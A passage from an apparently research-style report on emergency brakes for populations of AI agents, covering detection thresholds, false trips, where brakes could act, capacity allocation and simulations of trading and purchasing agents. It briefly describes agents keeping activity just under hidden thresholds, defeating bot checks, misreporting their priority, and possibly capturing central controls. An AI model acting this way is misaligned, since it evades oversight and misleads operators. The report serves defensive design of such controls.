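| 5 | 131 | 21 | 44 |
| 6 | 122 | 12 | 56 |
| 7 | 139 | 29 | 85 |
| 8 | 128 | 18 | 103 |

The brake acts in minute 8, although no single reading came near 150. A surge to 1,000 requests would trigger it within a minute. A larger slack or a higher threshold reduces false trips but delays the response to a real change.

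Alqithami (2025) used this method in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, in simulations of up to 500 software agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than built on language models. When some agents attacked the system, the median delay before detection was 71 steps, and a quarter of cases took more than 177. A 71-step delay is short enough for most marketplaces if each step lasts one second, but if each lasts a minute, the switching surge is over before the brake acts.

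His version also adjusts its threshold, raising it after each alarm and lowering it slightly after each check without one, until alarms occur at a chosen rate. Alarms are allowed on 5% of steps in total, which at one check a minute would mean 72 a day. That may be acceptable for the mild penalties that Alqithami's system applies first, but not for a brake that stops a market. The automatic adjustment also can't distinguish false alarms from real ones, so a long emergency would raise the threshold too.

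CUSUM limits the damage a careful attacker can do but doesn't prevent it. Alqithami assumes that hostile agents know the threshold and may try to stay just under it. On the comparison site, a group that kept the total at 109 requests a minute would never trigger the brake, but it could never add more than about a tenth to normal traffic for long.

### How often a brake would trip by mistake

A brake that checks its signal continuously has many chances to trip by mistake. If it checks once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false trip, it would stop agents by mistake about five times a year. With seven such signals, any of which could trip the brake, that would rise to about 37 times a year. For a single signal to cause only one false trip in ten years, the chance at each check would have to be about 1 in 5.3 million.

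If real emergencies are rare, most trips will be false. Suppose a dangerous surge happens once every five years and the brake always catches it. Over those five years, it would trip about 26 times by mistake and once for good reason. Deployers would soon treat a halt as a malfunction and press for exemptions or for someone to turn the brake off.

These figures count every check that trips. In practice, readings from neighbouring minutes are similar, so false trips would tend to cluster and cause fewer separate interruptions. This similarity also makes it less useful to require two high readings in a row, because a harmless burst of traffic that lasts five minutes produces five high readings. The chance of two readings both being high by accident would be 1 in 10 billion only if the readings were independent. A second signal with different causes gives better protection. For example, the comparison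 site might act only when switching requests are high and retailers also report that they are short of supply.

Measuring such small chances requires a lot of ordinary traffic. A false trip that happens once in 100,000 checks would appear, on average, once in 69 days of data, so an operator would need a year or more of data for even a rough estimate. Agent traffic is growing so fast that, by the end of that period, the first months of data would no longer represent normal conditions. Operators could instead start with a high threshold and record when lower ones would have tripped, as Pelsser and colleagues recommended for route flap damping.

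### Secret and published thresholds

Reid and colleagues write that the trigger conditions for a brake on a shared resource must be hidden from participants so that their agents do not game them. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their bursts of transactions just below any fixed threshold, so they also recommend hidden measures, which would change over time as in a financial audit. US stock exchanges, by contrast, publish their exact percentage thresholds.

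If the operator publishes the threshold and the length of the halt, a deployer can build an agent that saves its work, warns its user and waits. The deployer can also test the agent against the rule beforehand and complain if the operator breaks it. If the threshold is secret, a deployer whose agents lost money in a halt cannot tell whether the halt was justified.

The case for keeping the threshold secret depends on who might game it. One household's agent among a million can't keep the total below the threshold, so it has no reason to hold back, but it does have a reason to hurry if it expects a halt. Economists describe this rush towards a known threshold in stock markets. Only an owner or group with a large share of the traffic can keep the total just under the threshold. This does little damage if the signal measures the harm directly, because a group that leaves enough credits in a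 shared pool, for example, is doing what the brake is meant to achieve. It matters more if the signal is only a rough substitute for the harm, since a group could keep the number of transactions low while making each one ten times larger.

The threshold is also hard to keep secret. If trading continues at 18 times the usual level on Monday and stops at 22 times on Thursday, anyone who recorded both knows that a fixed threshold lies between those two levels. Large deployers would learn this sooner than small ones because they have more agents making observations.

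An operator could publish the signal, the action and the rule for release, but draw the threshold at random each day from a published range, say between 15 and 25 times normal traffic. Deployers could then prepare for a halt, but nobody could run at 24 times normal and be sure of not triggering one. The operator could reveal each day's threshold afterwards so that others could check it. Agents might still hurry to act before a halt once traffic reached 15 times normal. How language-model agents would respond to such a range is an open question.

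Publishing the rule is also a separate decision from publishing the live reading. The experiment with two servers suggests that showing every agent the current count can make them move together. Giving each agent different information may help prevent this. Ezaki and colleagues gave agents numbers with no instructions on how to use them. With two of the models, groups whose members received different numbers spread their requests better than groups whose members all received the same number. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), agents given the same identifier often derived the same decision from it.

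### Who holds the data

Records are split among deployers, which hampers investigations and also prevents any one deployer from calculating most of these signals. Reid and colleagues call this the population-scale monitoring gap. A company may have complete logs of its 5,000 shopping agents and still not know that two million others are about to place the same order.

Other organisations have more of the data, but none has all of it. A payment network can add up purchases across many marketplaces, but it has no data on agents until they are ready to pay. A model provider can count the requests that reach its model, but it often can't tell what the agents did with the answers, and it has no record of agents that use a competitor's model. If a million agents leave one marketplace for another in an afternoon, the first records a drop in sales and the second a rise, and someone has to combine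 the two sets of records to detect the switch.

A single platform can do much of the monitoring alone. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed activity, popularity and discussions on Moltbook, the social network for agents, without examining how any individual agent worked. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) proposes an early-warning signal for populations whose members are about to split into different roles. As the split approaches, the population takes longer and longer to settle after a small disturbance. But an outside monitor would need access to the platform's data, and the warning disappears if agents are deployed too quickly.

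Reid and colleagues recommend shared instruments that combine data from all participants when agents work across platforms under a common agreement. Each marketplace could report only its total number of switching requests per minute, which would reveal little about its customers. The combined signal would still have to wait for the slowest report, and a missing report could look like a fall in traffic. A marketplace that feared losing business in a halt would also have a reason to underreport.

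On the open internet, agents may deal with one another without a platform between them or an agreement that covers them all. According to Reid and colleagues, there is by default no place to monitor the whole population and no organisation to do it, and methods that estimate the total from partial data are at an early stage. For now, someone could measure signals only at a single marketplace, payment network or shared service.

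## Where a brake on agents could act and whom it would slow

A brake needs a signal and a place where somebody can delay or refuse what agents do. On a power grid, the equivalent place is the relay on each feeder. An agent's work passes through several companies' systems before it has any effect, and each company could hold it up, but no single company handles every agent.

### A market built around its brakes

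Tomašev and colleagues avoid this difficulty by designing a market that is separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Every agent's identity must be tied to a verified legal owner. All transactions pass through the market's own systems, so its operator can slow any of them.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a brake with several tiers. At the lowest, the market automatically raises the cost of transactions or imposes rate limits. It can apply these to particular fast-moving agents (an agent-level limit) or to a whole section of the market (a population-level brake). At the highest tier, it pauses all "non-essential" agent activity. Full operation resumes once an investigation has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. A separate emergency control would switch off risky kinds of tool, such as those that let agents modify themselves. Tomašev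 and colleagues give no thresholds for moving between tiers and do not define "essential".

The separation makes agents less useful, because they are valuable mainly for what they do in the outside world. Every connection to that world also lets problems spread into it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central controls and disable them or use them as a weapon. The proposal is for a future market and offers no way to slow today's shopping agents, which work on the open web.

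### One organisation, shared rules or nobody

Reid and colleagues first ask who governs the agents. If one organisation runs them all, it can stop any of them, and it can limit how many sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task) run at once and how much they consume. Among other controls, they recommend a population-level brake triggered by a shortage of human attention. The organisation sets a maximum workload for the people who approve agents' actions, and when requests exceed it, the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. If ten reviewers can each check 30 requests an hour and the agents send 450, the system has to hold back 150.

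When several organisations use a marketplace under shared rules, none of them can stop another's agents. The brake therefore has to be part of the marketplace, and participants have to accept it when they join. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace should charge for or ration shared resources, and move from throttling to a full pause as total use rises. They also propose clearance periods, during which a deployer can cancel a transaction before it takes effect.

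Nobody governs the open internet as a whole. A deployer can cap its own agents' actions and refuse risky dealings, but a halt across platforms would need operators to act together. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought those operators together and that the operators' legal protection was unclear.

An organisation can leave the first setting without noticing. If a shop builds a help service for human customers and some of them send agents instead, the shop now deals with agents it cannot stop.

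### Model providers

A model provider can count requests from every customer and refuse them within seconds. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, as of late 2026, an organisation can make 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2 on the Start tier and 13,000 on the Scale tier. Separate caps apply to the amount of text going in and out. Each limit applies to one organisation, and the documentation lists none for all customers together. A thousand organisations on the Start tier could therefore send 4 million requests a minute without any exceeding its request limit.

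Anthropic also limits how fast an organisation's use can grow. This "ramp limit" equals the organisation's highest recent use per minute plus a fixed step. Suppose the peak is 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and the step is 20,000. The organisation can use up to 120,000 tokens in the next minute and 140,000 in the one after, so doubling its use takes five minutes. The limit would slow a surge from one large deployer much more than a surge from thousands of small ones, because every organisation can always use a certain starting amount immediately.

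The monthly spending cap, $500 on the Start tier and $200,000 on the Scale tier, is a population-level brake on a small scale. Suppose a company on the Start tier runs fifty agents, and one gets stuck in a loop and uses up the budget by the 12th. All fifty stop until the first of the next month, unless the company obtains a higher limit. A company can reduce the damage by dividing its agents between workspaces with separate limits.

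OpenAI, Google and AWS also publish rate limits, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on AI models in use. The providers set these limits for billing, preventing abuse and sharing capacity. A provider could also use them as a wider brake, because it can change them without building anything new. In an emergency, it could cut every customer's limit by 40% at once.

Such a cut, like shutting down a model, would also affect agents that had nothing to do with the emergency. The provider could try to spare them by checking what each request was for, but Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring model training.

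The same model can also reach customers by more than one route. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* explains that Anthropic directly manages the limits for Claude Platform on AWS. On Amazon Bedrock, another AWS service that offers Claude, customers adjust their limits through AWS's quota system. Slowing every agent that uses Claude could therefore require action by more than one company.

### Companies that host agents

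Some companies run the whole agent for their customers, including the program that carries out the model's decisions. Such a host can follow a task from instruction to result and pause the agent between steps. Meta could in principle do this for Muse.

Existing limits mostly restrict how quickly customers start and manage agents. Anthropic's hosting service allows each organisation 300 creation requests a minute, or at most 18,000 new agent sessions an hour. This limit does not restrict what the agents do once they are running. Google's limits for its hosting service range from 10 to 10,000 requests a minute, depending on the operation.

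Ansari reports that all four providers already let deployers specify which tools an agent may use and what it may do with them. A host could use the same mechanism as a more selective brake, turning off purchases for all its agents while they continued to search, write and answer questions.

Deployers can also install their own brake. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that sits between a deployer's agents and the model provider. It pauses agents when little of the provider's limit remains. It also adjusts how many run at once by additive increase and multiplicative decrease, the method internet senders use, but it responds to slow responses instead of lost packets. This protects the deployer's own work without using information about other deployers' agents.

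Hosts cannot slow agents that people run on their own computers, such as those run with OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal agent. If the user connects OpenClaw to a commercial model, the model provider can still slow the agent.

### Websites and tool services

A website or tool service can slow every agent that contacts it, whatever model the agent uses and wherever it runs. It also has the best information about its own condition, such as how many rooms a hotel has left. Its main difficulty is telling agents from people.

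*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites stop blocking all agents and instead give them different rate limits based on their declared purpose and whether they prove whom they represent. An anonymous personal agent would get the same limited free access as an anonymous human visitor. An agent that proved whom it represented would get the benefits of that person's subscription. Each publisher would set its own limits.

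These limits apply to each agent, but a website could lower them all when its total traffic passed a threshold. The scheme depends on honest declarations, but Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce disclosure, and that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles meant to keep software out. An agent with a reason to hurry could use the pages meant for people. If the website then slowed everyone, it would delay human customers because of a surge that agents caused.

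A brake at one website may also send agents to its competitors. If a comparison site queues switching requests, an agent looking for the quickest result may go straight to the energy retailer, which has no queue.

### Payment networks

A payment network could slow purchases at thousands of shops at once. Several networks can now recognise agents. Besides Mastercard's Agent Pay, Reid and colleagues list Visa's and Stripe's systems for agent payments. A network that recognises agents could delay their purchases without slowing people's card payments.

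This would be a new use of the systems. Reid and colleagues describe how Agent Pay identifies an agent's purchase but mention no limit on agents' total spending. A bank can already decline a payment that looks suspicious, but it judges one customer at a time, so it would not stop a million ordinary purchases.

A brake on agents' payments would miss an agent that enters its user's card number on a website as the user would. Many harmful surges involve no payment at the time. A household can switch energy supplier today and pay its first bill next month, and agents that post messages or change software may never pay anyone. Payment also comes late in a task, when the agent may already have made other commitments that depend on the payment.

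### Cloud companies and self-hosted models

Cloud companies rent out the computers on which many agents and models run. They know who pays for each machine and how much computing it does, but usually not what the computing is for. Researchers cited by Ansari have proposed that these companies check customers' identities and keep records for regulators, as banks do. This is easier to do for a few customers training large models than for the huge number of small, automated requests that agents generate. Slowing a rented machine could also slow a shop's website or a clinic's appointment system running on it.

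The cloud does reach some agents that model providers miss. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal numerical values, and run it without the developer's involvement. If the user rents a server for it, the cloud company can slow that server. If it runs on the user's own computer, nobody upstream can:

| Agent | Model provider | Agent host | Cloud company | Website or payment service |
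|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent with a commercial model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it rents the machines | Yes |
| Agent on a home computer with a commercial model | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model on a home computer | No | No | No | Yes |

The brakes in the last column work only when the agent uses a website or payment service that has one. Two self-hosted agents that deal with each other directly may use neither kind of service.

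Ansari makes a similar distinction. Most of the controls he examines have a commercial basis today, but he finds that they work only when the deployer cooperates and the user has limited technical skill. Someone who retrains a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although controls outside the model can survive. This favours putting a brake at the service that would be harmed. Model providers and hosts can also reduce the traffic that reaches that service.

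### Sharing out the cut

Once a brake acts, an allocation rule has to divide the remaining capacity. Suppose agents on a marketplace attempt 10,000 actions a minute, and the brake must reduce this to 6,000. If the marketplace lets 2,000 essential actions through, the other 8,000 compete for 4,000 places, so the brake cuts them by half. The cut grows quickly as more actions gain protection:

| Protected actions | Other actions | Places left for them | Cut to the others |
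|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 100% |

The simplest way to share the 4,000 places is to slow every unprotected agent to half speed. All of them keep working, but tasks with tight deadlines may fail. The marketplace also has to decide whether to give equal shares to agents or to owners. Equal shares for each agent would favour owners who run many, as a cap on each agent's posts would on Moltbook. Equal shares for each owner would be fairer, but the marketplace would need to know who owns which agents.

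Random selection needs no judgement about anyone's importance, but it works badly if the marketplace draws lots for each action. If each action has a 50% chance of refusal, a task that takes ten actions in a row has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finishing without a refusal. Almost every agent would have to retry, which would add traffic. If the marketplace draws lots for whole tasks instead, half of them run at full speed and the others wait. The marketplace then needs a way to recognise actions that belong to the same task, such as a ticket that the agent shows with each action.

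With rotation, half the agents might work for ten minutes and then wait while the other half works. Every agent gets a turn, and deployers can plan for the waits. But each changeover releases thousands of waiting agents at once unless the marketplace staggers their return, and an owner who can register a second agent in the other group never has to wait.

A fee lets deployers decide how urgent their work is. The marketplace raises the fee until agents attempt only 6,000 actions a minute. A household that needs electricity by tomorrow might pay a dollar to go first, while one that wants to save two dollars a month would probably wait for the fee to disappear. Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small taxes on dealings between agents, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trades, and accept that these have drawbacks. One is that what deployers will pay depends on their wealth as well as their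 need. Another is that an agent told to finish a job may pay any fee unless its deployer has set a maximum.

Fees can also target the behaviour that causes the harm. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, agents add material to a shared database, and duplicates make it slower and less accurate. An agent whose contribution is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, and one that adds something new would pay little.

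Priority classes serve the most important work first. Anthropic already sells a version of this called Priority Tier, in which it handles requests from customers with reserved capacity ahead of all others, even at peak times. The customer's contract determines the priority, regardless of what the agent is doing.

### Who decides what is essential

Any protected class gives deployers a reason to claim that their actions belong to it. In the example above, an honest deployer with 100 ordinary actions gets 50 of them through, but it could get all 100 through by marking them as essential. Once deployers have falsely marked 4,000 actions, protected work fills all 6,000 places and none of the honest deployers' ordinary actions get through. Deployers therefore lose more by being honest as others cheat. Reid and colleagues warn that agents themselves may misreport their priority or need when they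 compete for a shared resource, even if nobody told them to.

Tomašev and colleagues would have agents register for roles, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and information they could use. Only certified agents with good enough security could act in high-stakes areas. Such a certificate would show that an agent is fit for a job, but not that each of its actions is urgent. The label "essential" should therefore apply to each action rather than to the agent, since a hospital's purchasing agent may order blood one minute and office chairs the next.

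No single party is well placed to decide which actions are essential. The deployer knows why its agent needs something but gains by exaggerating the need. The marketplace can tell an order for blood from an order for chairs, but not a routine order from an emergency. A regulator has less to gain either way but could not examine thousands of requests a minute. A workable arrangement might have a regulator or industry body define essential categories in advance, deployers mark their own actions, and the marketplace check a sample afterwards.

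A quota would discourage false claims in the meantime. If the hospital may mark only 200 of its 1,000 actions a minute as urgent, a mark used on chairs is not available for blood. Google limits its own teams similarly. The weakness of a fixed quota is that the hospital may have far more urgent work than usual in the emergency that triggers the brake. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-consequence tasks and lose it if they behave maliciously or negligently. A marketplace could also take deposits against false claims of urgency.

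The list of essential work also has to include whatever that work depends on. In Texas, operators cut power to gas facilities that supplied power stations. A brake on agents could similarly stop the agent responsible for repairing the overloaded service.

### What a stopped agent does with unfinished work

Suppose an AI agent booking a trip has bought a non-refundable flight and put a 20-minute hold on a hotel room. If a brake then freezes the agent for an hour, the hold expires and the user has a flight but nowhere to stay. An agent moving a company's records to a new database could do worse damage by stopping halfway, with some records in each place.

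A brake may be safer if it lets agents keep running and blocks only new irreversible actions. An agent could still search, save its progress, cancel reservations and warn its user, but it could not start another purchase, sign a contract or delete data. In the travel example, trips that the agent had not started booking would wait. The half-booked trip would need an exception so that the agent could pay for the room, and the marketplace would have to limit such exceptions to transactions already in progress when the brake acted.

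The best time to block an action is before it affects another organisation. After that point, Reid and colleagues note, a deployer cannot reverse a commitment on its own, because the supplier may already have shipped the goods. Clearance periods would help. If purchases normally took effect after an hour, the marketplace could extend that period during an emergency and let deployers cancel.

The brake's location also affects whether an agent can tidy up. If a marketplace refuses an order, the agent can still use its model to work out what to cancel and whom to tell. If the model provider cuts the agent off, it cannot plan anything. Deployers could prepare for this with a fixed shutdown routine, a program that runs without the model and saves the agent's work, releases its reservations and notifies the user.

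Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has handed to others. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent pass a shutdown signal to all its sub-agents, and that each sub-agent also have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking every task an agent delegates, so that an overseer could stop the whole group and resume it safely if the interruption proved unnecessary.

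The agent also needs to know why it has stopped. Anthropic's error messages already distinguish rate limits from the spending cap. A rate-limit message usually includes the number of seconds to wait, while a spending-cap message has a different code because retrying will fail until access resumes. A population-level brake would also need its own code. Without one, an agent could mistake the halt for a fault and retry, or take its order to another marketplace and shift the surge there.

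Blocking irreversible actions does not prevent every harm. A million agents that each hold a hotel room for 20 minutes could fill a city's hotels without buying anything, and agents that only read pages can still overload a website. Some irreversible actions prevent harm, such as a payment that keeps a family's electricity connected. The operator therefore has to choose which actions to block for each kind of emergency, and deployers need that list in advance to build agents that can stop safely.

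## Brakes on agents that all buy or sell at once

Two simulations from 2026 test brakes on agents that all buy or sell at once. Wang and Saxena simulate agents that hold the same share and sell it after a false headline. *The Irreversibility Budget* simulates one company's purchasing agents, which all see the same price alert and buy. Most of the brakes react to a falling price or a growing loss, but one blocks an order before it can add to the loss.

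Regulators are already interested in the stock-market case. In July, Computer Weekly published *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). In November, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee.

### How three models react to a headline

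Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models trade. They gave gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini) a position of 300 shares each and asked for an order to buy, sell or hold. The 108 situations varied by company (one of three), by price movement over the past five minutes, and by whether the position was new or down 3%. Half also included an unsourced report that the US market regulator was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered three times in each situation.

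DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they read the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Almost every sale covered the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek tended to sell a losing position after a large fall and did so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6%. Gemini sometimes sold then too, but it often bought more after a fall if its position was new.

Some or all of the models also sold in response to hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything in response to a fake press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. Responses to a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 were mixed. Luna almost always held, usually because the tweet was unconfirmed. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when it said "the President". It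 had apparently recognised the original hoax from its training data, which would not help against a new one.

### From a few sales to a crash

The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100 a share, for an hour in one-second steps. Sales push the price down. Value traders, which follow a simple rule and use no language model, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, so selling a given number of shares faster lowers the price more. A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 a second, which the value traders can match once the price is $2.50 below $100. This sale lowered the simulated price by 2.6%.

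Each agent manages 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, which is how long TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading program, took to reach a decision. Their decisions are spread over the same four minutes. Each agent buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model, and when it sells, it puts all its shares in one order. The false headline reaches 14 in 15 agents on average.

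Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% below $100 as a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused one in this share of runs:

| Agents | Runs that crashed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The rates for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these. The result also held when Luna made each agent's decisions live, without probabilities measured beforehand. In those runs, Luna saw prices that its own agents had already moved, and 200 agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs.

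Two hundred agents hold 60,000 shares in total, half as many as the sale that the market absorbed. If they sold at a steady rate over four minutes, the price would fall by about $3. But each agent sells its 300 shares in one block, and several blocks can arrive within a few seconds. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never crashed the market. Splitting did not help with 400 agents, because their sales would lower the price by nearly $6 even at a steady rate.

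The agents also worsened a crash that somebody else started. A sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, meant to resemble the 2010 flash crash, lowered the price by 9.2% with no agents in the market. The price fell by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and by 23.7% with 800, because the agents sold as the falling price put their positions into loss. Gemini agents had much less effect (with 400 of them, the price fell by 10.8%), and Luna agents had none, because they do not react to price movements.

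When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the same crash deepened to 35.9%, because they started selling sooner as the price fell.

### Four safeguards compared

Wang and Saxena tested four safeguards. An order freeze blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three times its usual 60-second variation. Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The fourth safeguard is Limit Up-Limit Down, the trading pause that US exchanges already use for single stocks.

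These are the average deepest falls below $100 with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Safeguard | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
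| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze provided most of the protection. The hard limits stopped the agents from deepening the 2010-sized crash, but 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold on the news before any of them had lost money. Each hard limit applies to one agent's own losses, but a falling price puts every agent that holds the share into loss at about the same time, so the limits stop many agents together.

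The effect of the limit depends on what it makes the agent do. Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss, which sells the position at the same 3% loss. Each forced sale then triggered others, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The freeze could not prevent this because it did not apply to stop-loss orders.

The source check worked perfectly against the invented headline, which had no second source, but it does nothing about agents that react to prices. It is also easy to defeat. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, as could happen if a second outlet copied the story, 88% of runs crashed. The real hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so checking only the sender's name would probably have let them through.

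A freeze could in theory trap investors in a share whose price should fall. Wang and Saxena tested this with true news that cut the share's value by 8%. Without safeguards, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the share's new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if the agents had not sold. With the freeze and the limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

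### Why the exchange pause missed the headline crash

The exchange pause never started in the 300 headline runs because the agents' sales took about four minutes to arrive, and the pause's reference price, a five-minute average, fell along with the market price.

Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average at the end includes one minute at $100 and four minutes that average $96, so it is $96.80. The lower band is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the share has lost 8% of its value and is still inside the band. A brief touch of the band would not have halted trading either, because of the 15-second wait. The band probably blocked some of the lowest trades, since the fall was 8.2% with it and 9.6% without it.

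In the 2010-sized crash, which was faster and deeper, trading paused about twice per run. The pauses limited the damage, but the agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

A tighter band for everyone would catch more of these crashes but would also interrupt human traders much more often. The freeze can use a far lower threshold because it stops only the agents. Random noise moves this simulated price by about a cent a second, so three times its usual variation over a minute is less than 25 cents on a $100 share.

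### A relay for trading agents

The order freeze works like a load-shedding relay on a power grid. A broker, or the software around an agent, could read the share price and block orders when it reaches a stored threshold, without checking whether the headline was true. All the agents see the same price, so the freezes would take effect together even if the brokers never communicated.

The freeze also needs no model call, which matters when one decision takes four minutes. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that describes such a halt. Seven have public code, and none of that code enforces a loss limit outside the model.

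Grid relays shed load in stages, but the freeze stops every agent at one threshold, including any that would buy. Some Gemini agents buy after a price fall, so freezing them removes part of the demand that would support the price.

A threshold this low also causes false trips. One agent's sale of 300 shares moves the simulated price by about 12 cents, so two or three sales in the same minute can trigger the freeze. In an hour with no shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents would spend an average of 24 minutes of every quiet hour frozen. Raising the threshold from three to five times the usual variation reduced false trips to 0.2 an hour for the DeepSeek agents and 1.5 for the Gemini agents. Combined with the hard limits, the higher threshold still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage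 points of its size without agents.

Every agent in these runs had the freeze. Real brokers might adopt it one at a time, and a broker without it could let its customers sell while everyone else's agents were frozen. Partial adoption can make a brake much less effective. In Hewlett-Packard's tests of a throttle on computer worms, throttles on half the machines barely slowed the worm.

### Fifty buyers and one budget

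A freeze triggered by the price can only start after some agents have sold. In the stock simulation this does little harm, because the price recovers. But a company that has ordered too much from its suppliers may still have to pay for the excess, so it needs a brake that takes effect before the orders go out.

*The Irreversibility Budget* proposes an exposure budget, a shared limit on possible loss. Exposure means the loss that would remain after refunds, cancellations and any other recovery. The company's software charges each order to the budget before letting it through. The simulated company has the same fifty agents, $50,000 order cap and $250,000 daily tolerance as the example of correct orders that add up to too much. It recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but sometimes much less, so the software charges 52% of the order's value, which covers the loss in 95% of cases.

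Suppose the company has used $200,000 of its budget, and agent A wants to place a $50,000 order. The software calculates a charge of $26,000, finds that it fits, and reserves it, which brings the total to $226,000. Before A's order goes through, agent B asks for an order of the same size. That would bring the total to $252,000, so the software refuses it. If A's purchase succeeds, the software confirms the charge and it stays on the account. If the supplier has no stock, the software cancels the reservation, the total returns to $200,000, and B can try again.

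Reserving first makes the budget work in a surge. If the software counted only completed orders, all fifty agents could check the total at the same moment, see $50,000 of free budget, and go ahead together.

The software sets the charge from the type of action, so an agent cannot pass off a non-refundable payment as refundable. If the software cannot identify the type, it charges the highest rate that might apply. It also keeps separate accounts for the agent, its workflow and the whole company, and an order must fit within what remains in each account.

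Sometimes it is unclear whether an action took effect, for example because the connection failed after the software sent an order. In such cases, *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that reserves computing resources in a similar way, counts the full reserved amount as used unless it has a better measurement. Its budgets cover model calls, text and data, not financial loss, so they could stop agents from using too much computing power but not from placing too many orders.

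### Reacting to losses or reserving in advance

The simulation runs for 1,000 steps. A price alert then makes each agent a hundred times more likely to place an order, and this lasts for 50 steps. The control that reacts to losses is a breaker that stops all the agents once their observed losses reach the $250,000 limit. The table gives average results over 300 runs, with the dollar amounts worked out from the company's tolerance:

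| Control | Multiple of the company's tolerance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits on each agent | 2.4 | $600,000 |
| Breaker that learns of losses 50 steps late | 2.2 | $550,000 |
| Breaker that learns of losses at once | 1.03 | $257,500 |
| Shared exposure budget | about 0.48 | $120,000 |

Separate limits failed in every run, although no agent broke its own limit. The breaker did well with perfect information, but a delay of 50 steps is as long as the whole surge, so most of the orders had gone out before it acted. In practice, a company often learns what an order will cost it only when it tries to cancel or resell the goods. A breaker that counted orders as they were placed would react sooner, but, like the budget, it would need an estimate of the loss on each one.

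With separate limits, the overspending reached 9.7 times the company's tolerance at 200 agents and 48 times at 1,000. These multiples follow from the set-up, which keeps the tolerance at $250,000 while losses grow in proportion to the number of agents. A real company with 1,000 agents might accept a larger total loss or give each agent a smaller limit, but a smaller limit would also block a single large order on a day when no other agent was buying.

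The shared budget kept losses near 0.48 times the tolerance at every population size, and none of the 300 runs with fifty agents exceeded the tolerance. Losses stay this low because each order counts against the budget at 52% of its value, the loss in an unusually bad outcome. A $250,000 budget therefore allows about $481,000 of orders, which lose 25% on average, or $120,000.

The shared budget also helped against an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small payments. Separate limits let the full amount through, while the shared budget let through $459,000 however small the payments were, because it adds up their exposure instead of checking each one against a cap.

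### The cost in refused work

A budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all the ordinary orders before the surge but only 14% of the orders placed during it. Some of the refused orders may have been good purchases, since buying early can make sense when a price is rising. After the surge, ordinary orders also had to wait until the company renewed the budget, because it had run out.

A larger budget blocks fewer orders but gives less protection. With a budget of twice the company's tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs. Giving each workflow its own share also helped. When one workflow spent excessively from a shared budget, another completed only 48% of its work. Capping the first workflow at 60% of the budget raised that to 89%. Letting someone approve a limited number of extra orders brought work after the surge back to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure.

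The basic allocation rule is first come, first served. An early order for office chairs can therefore use up room that an urgent order for spare parts needs an hour later.

### When the charges are wrong

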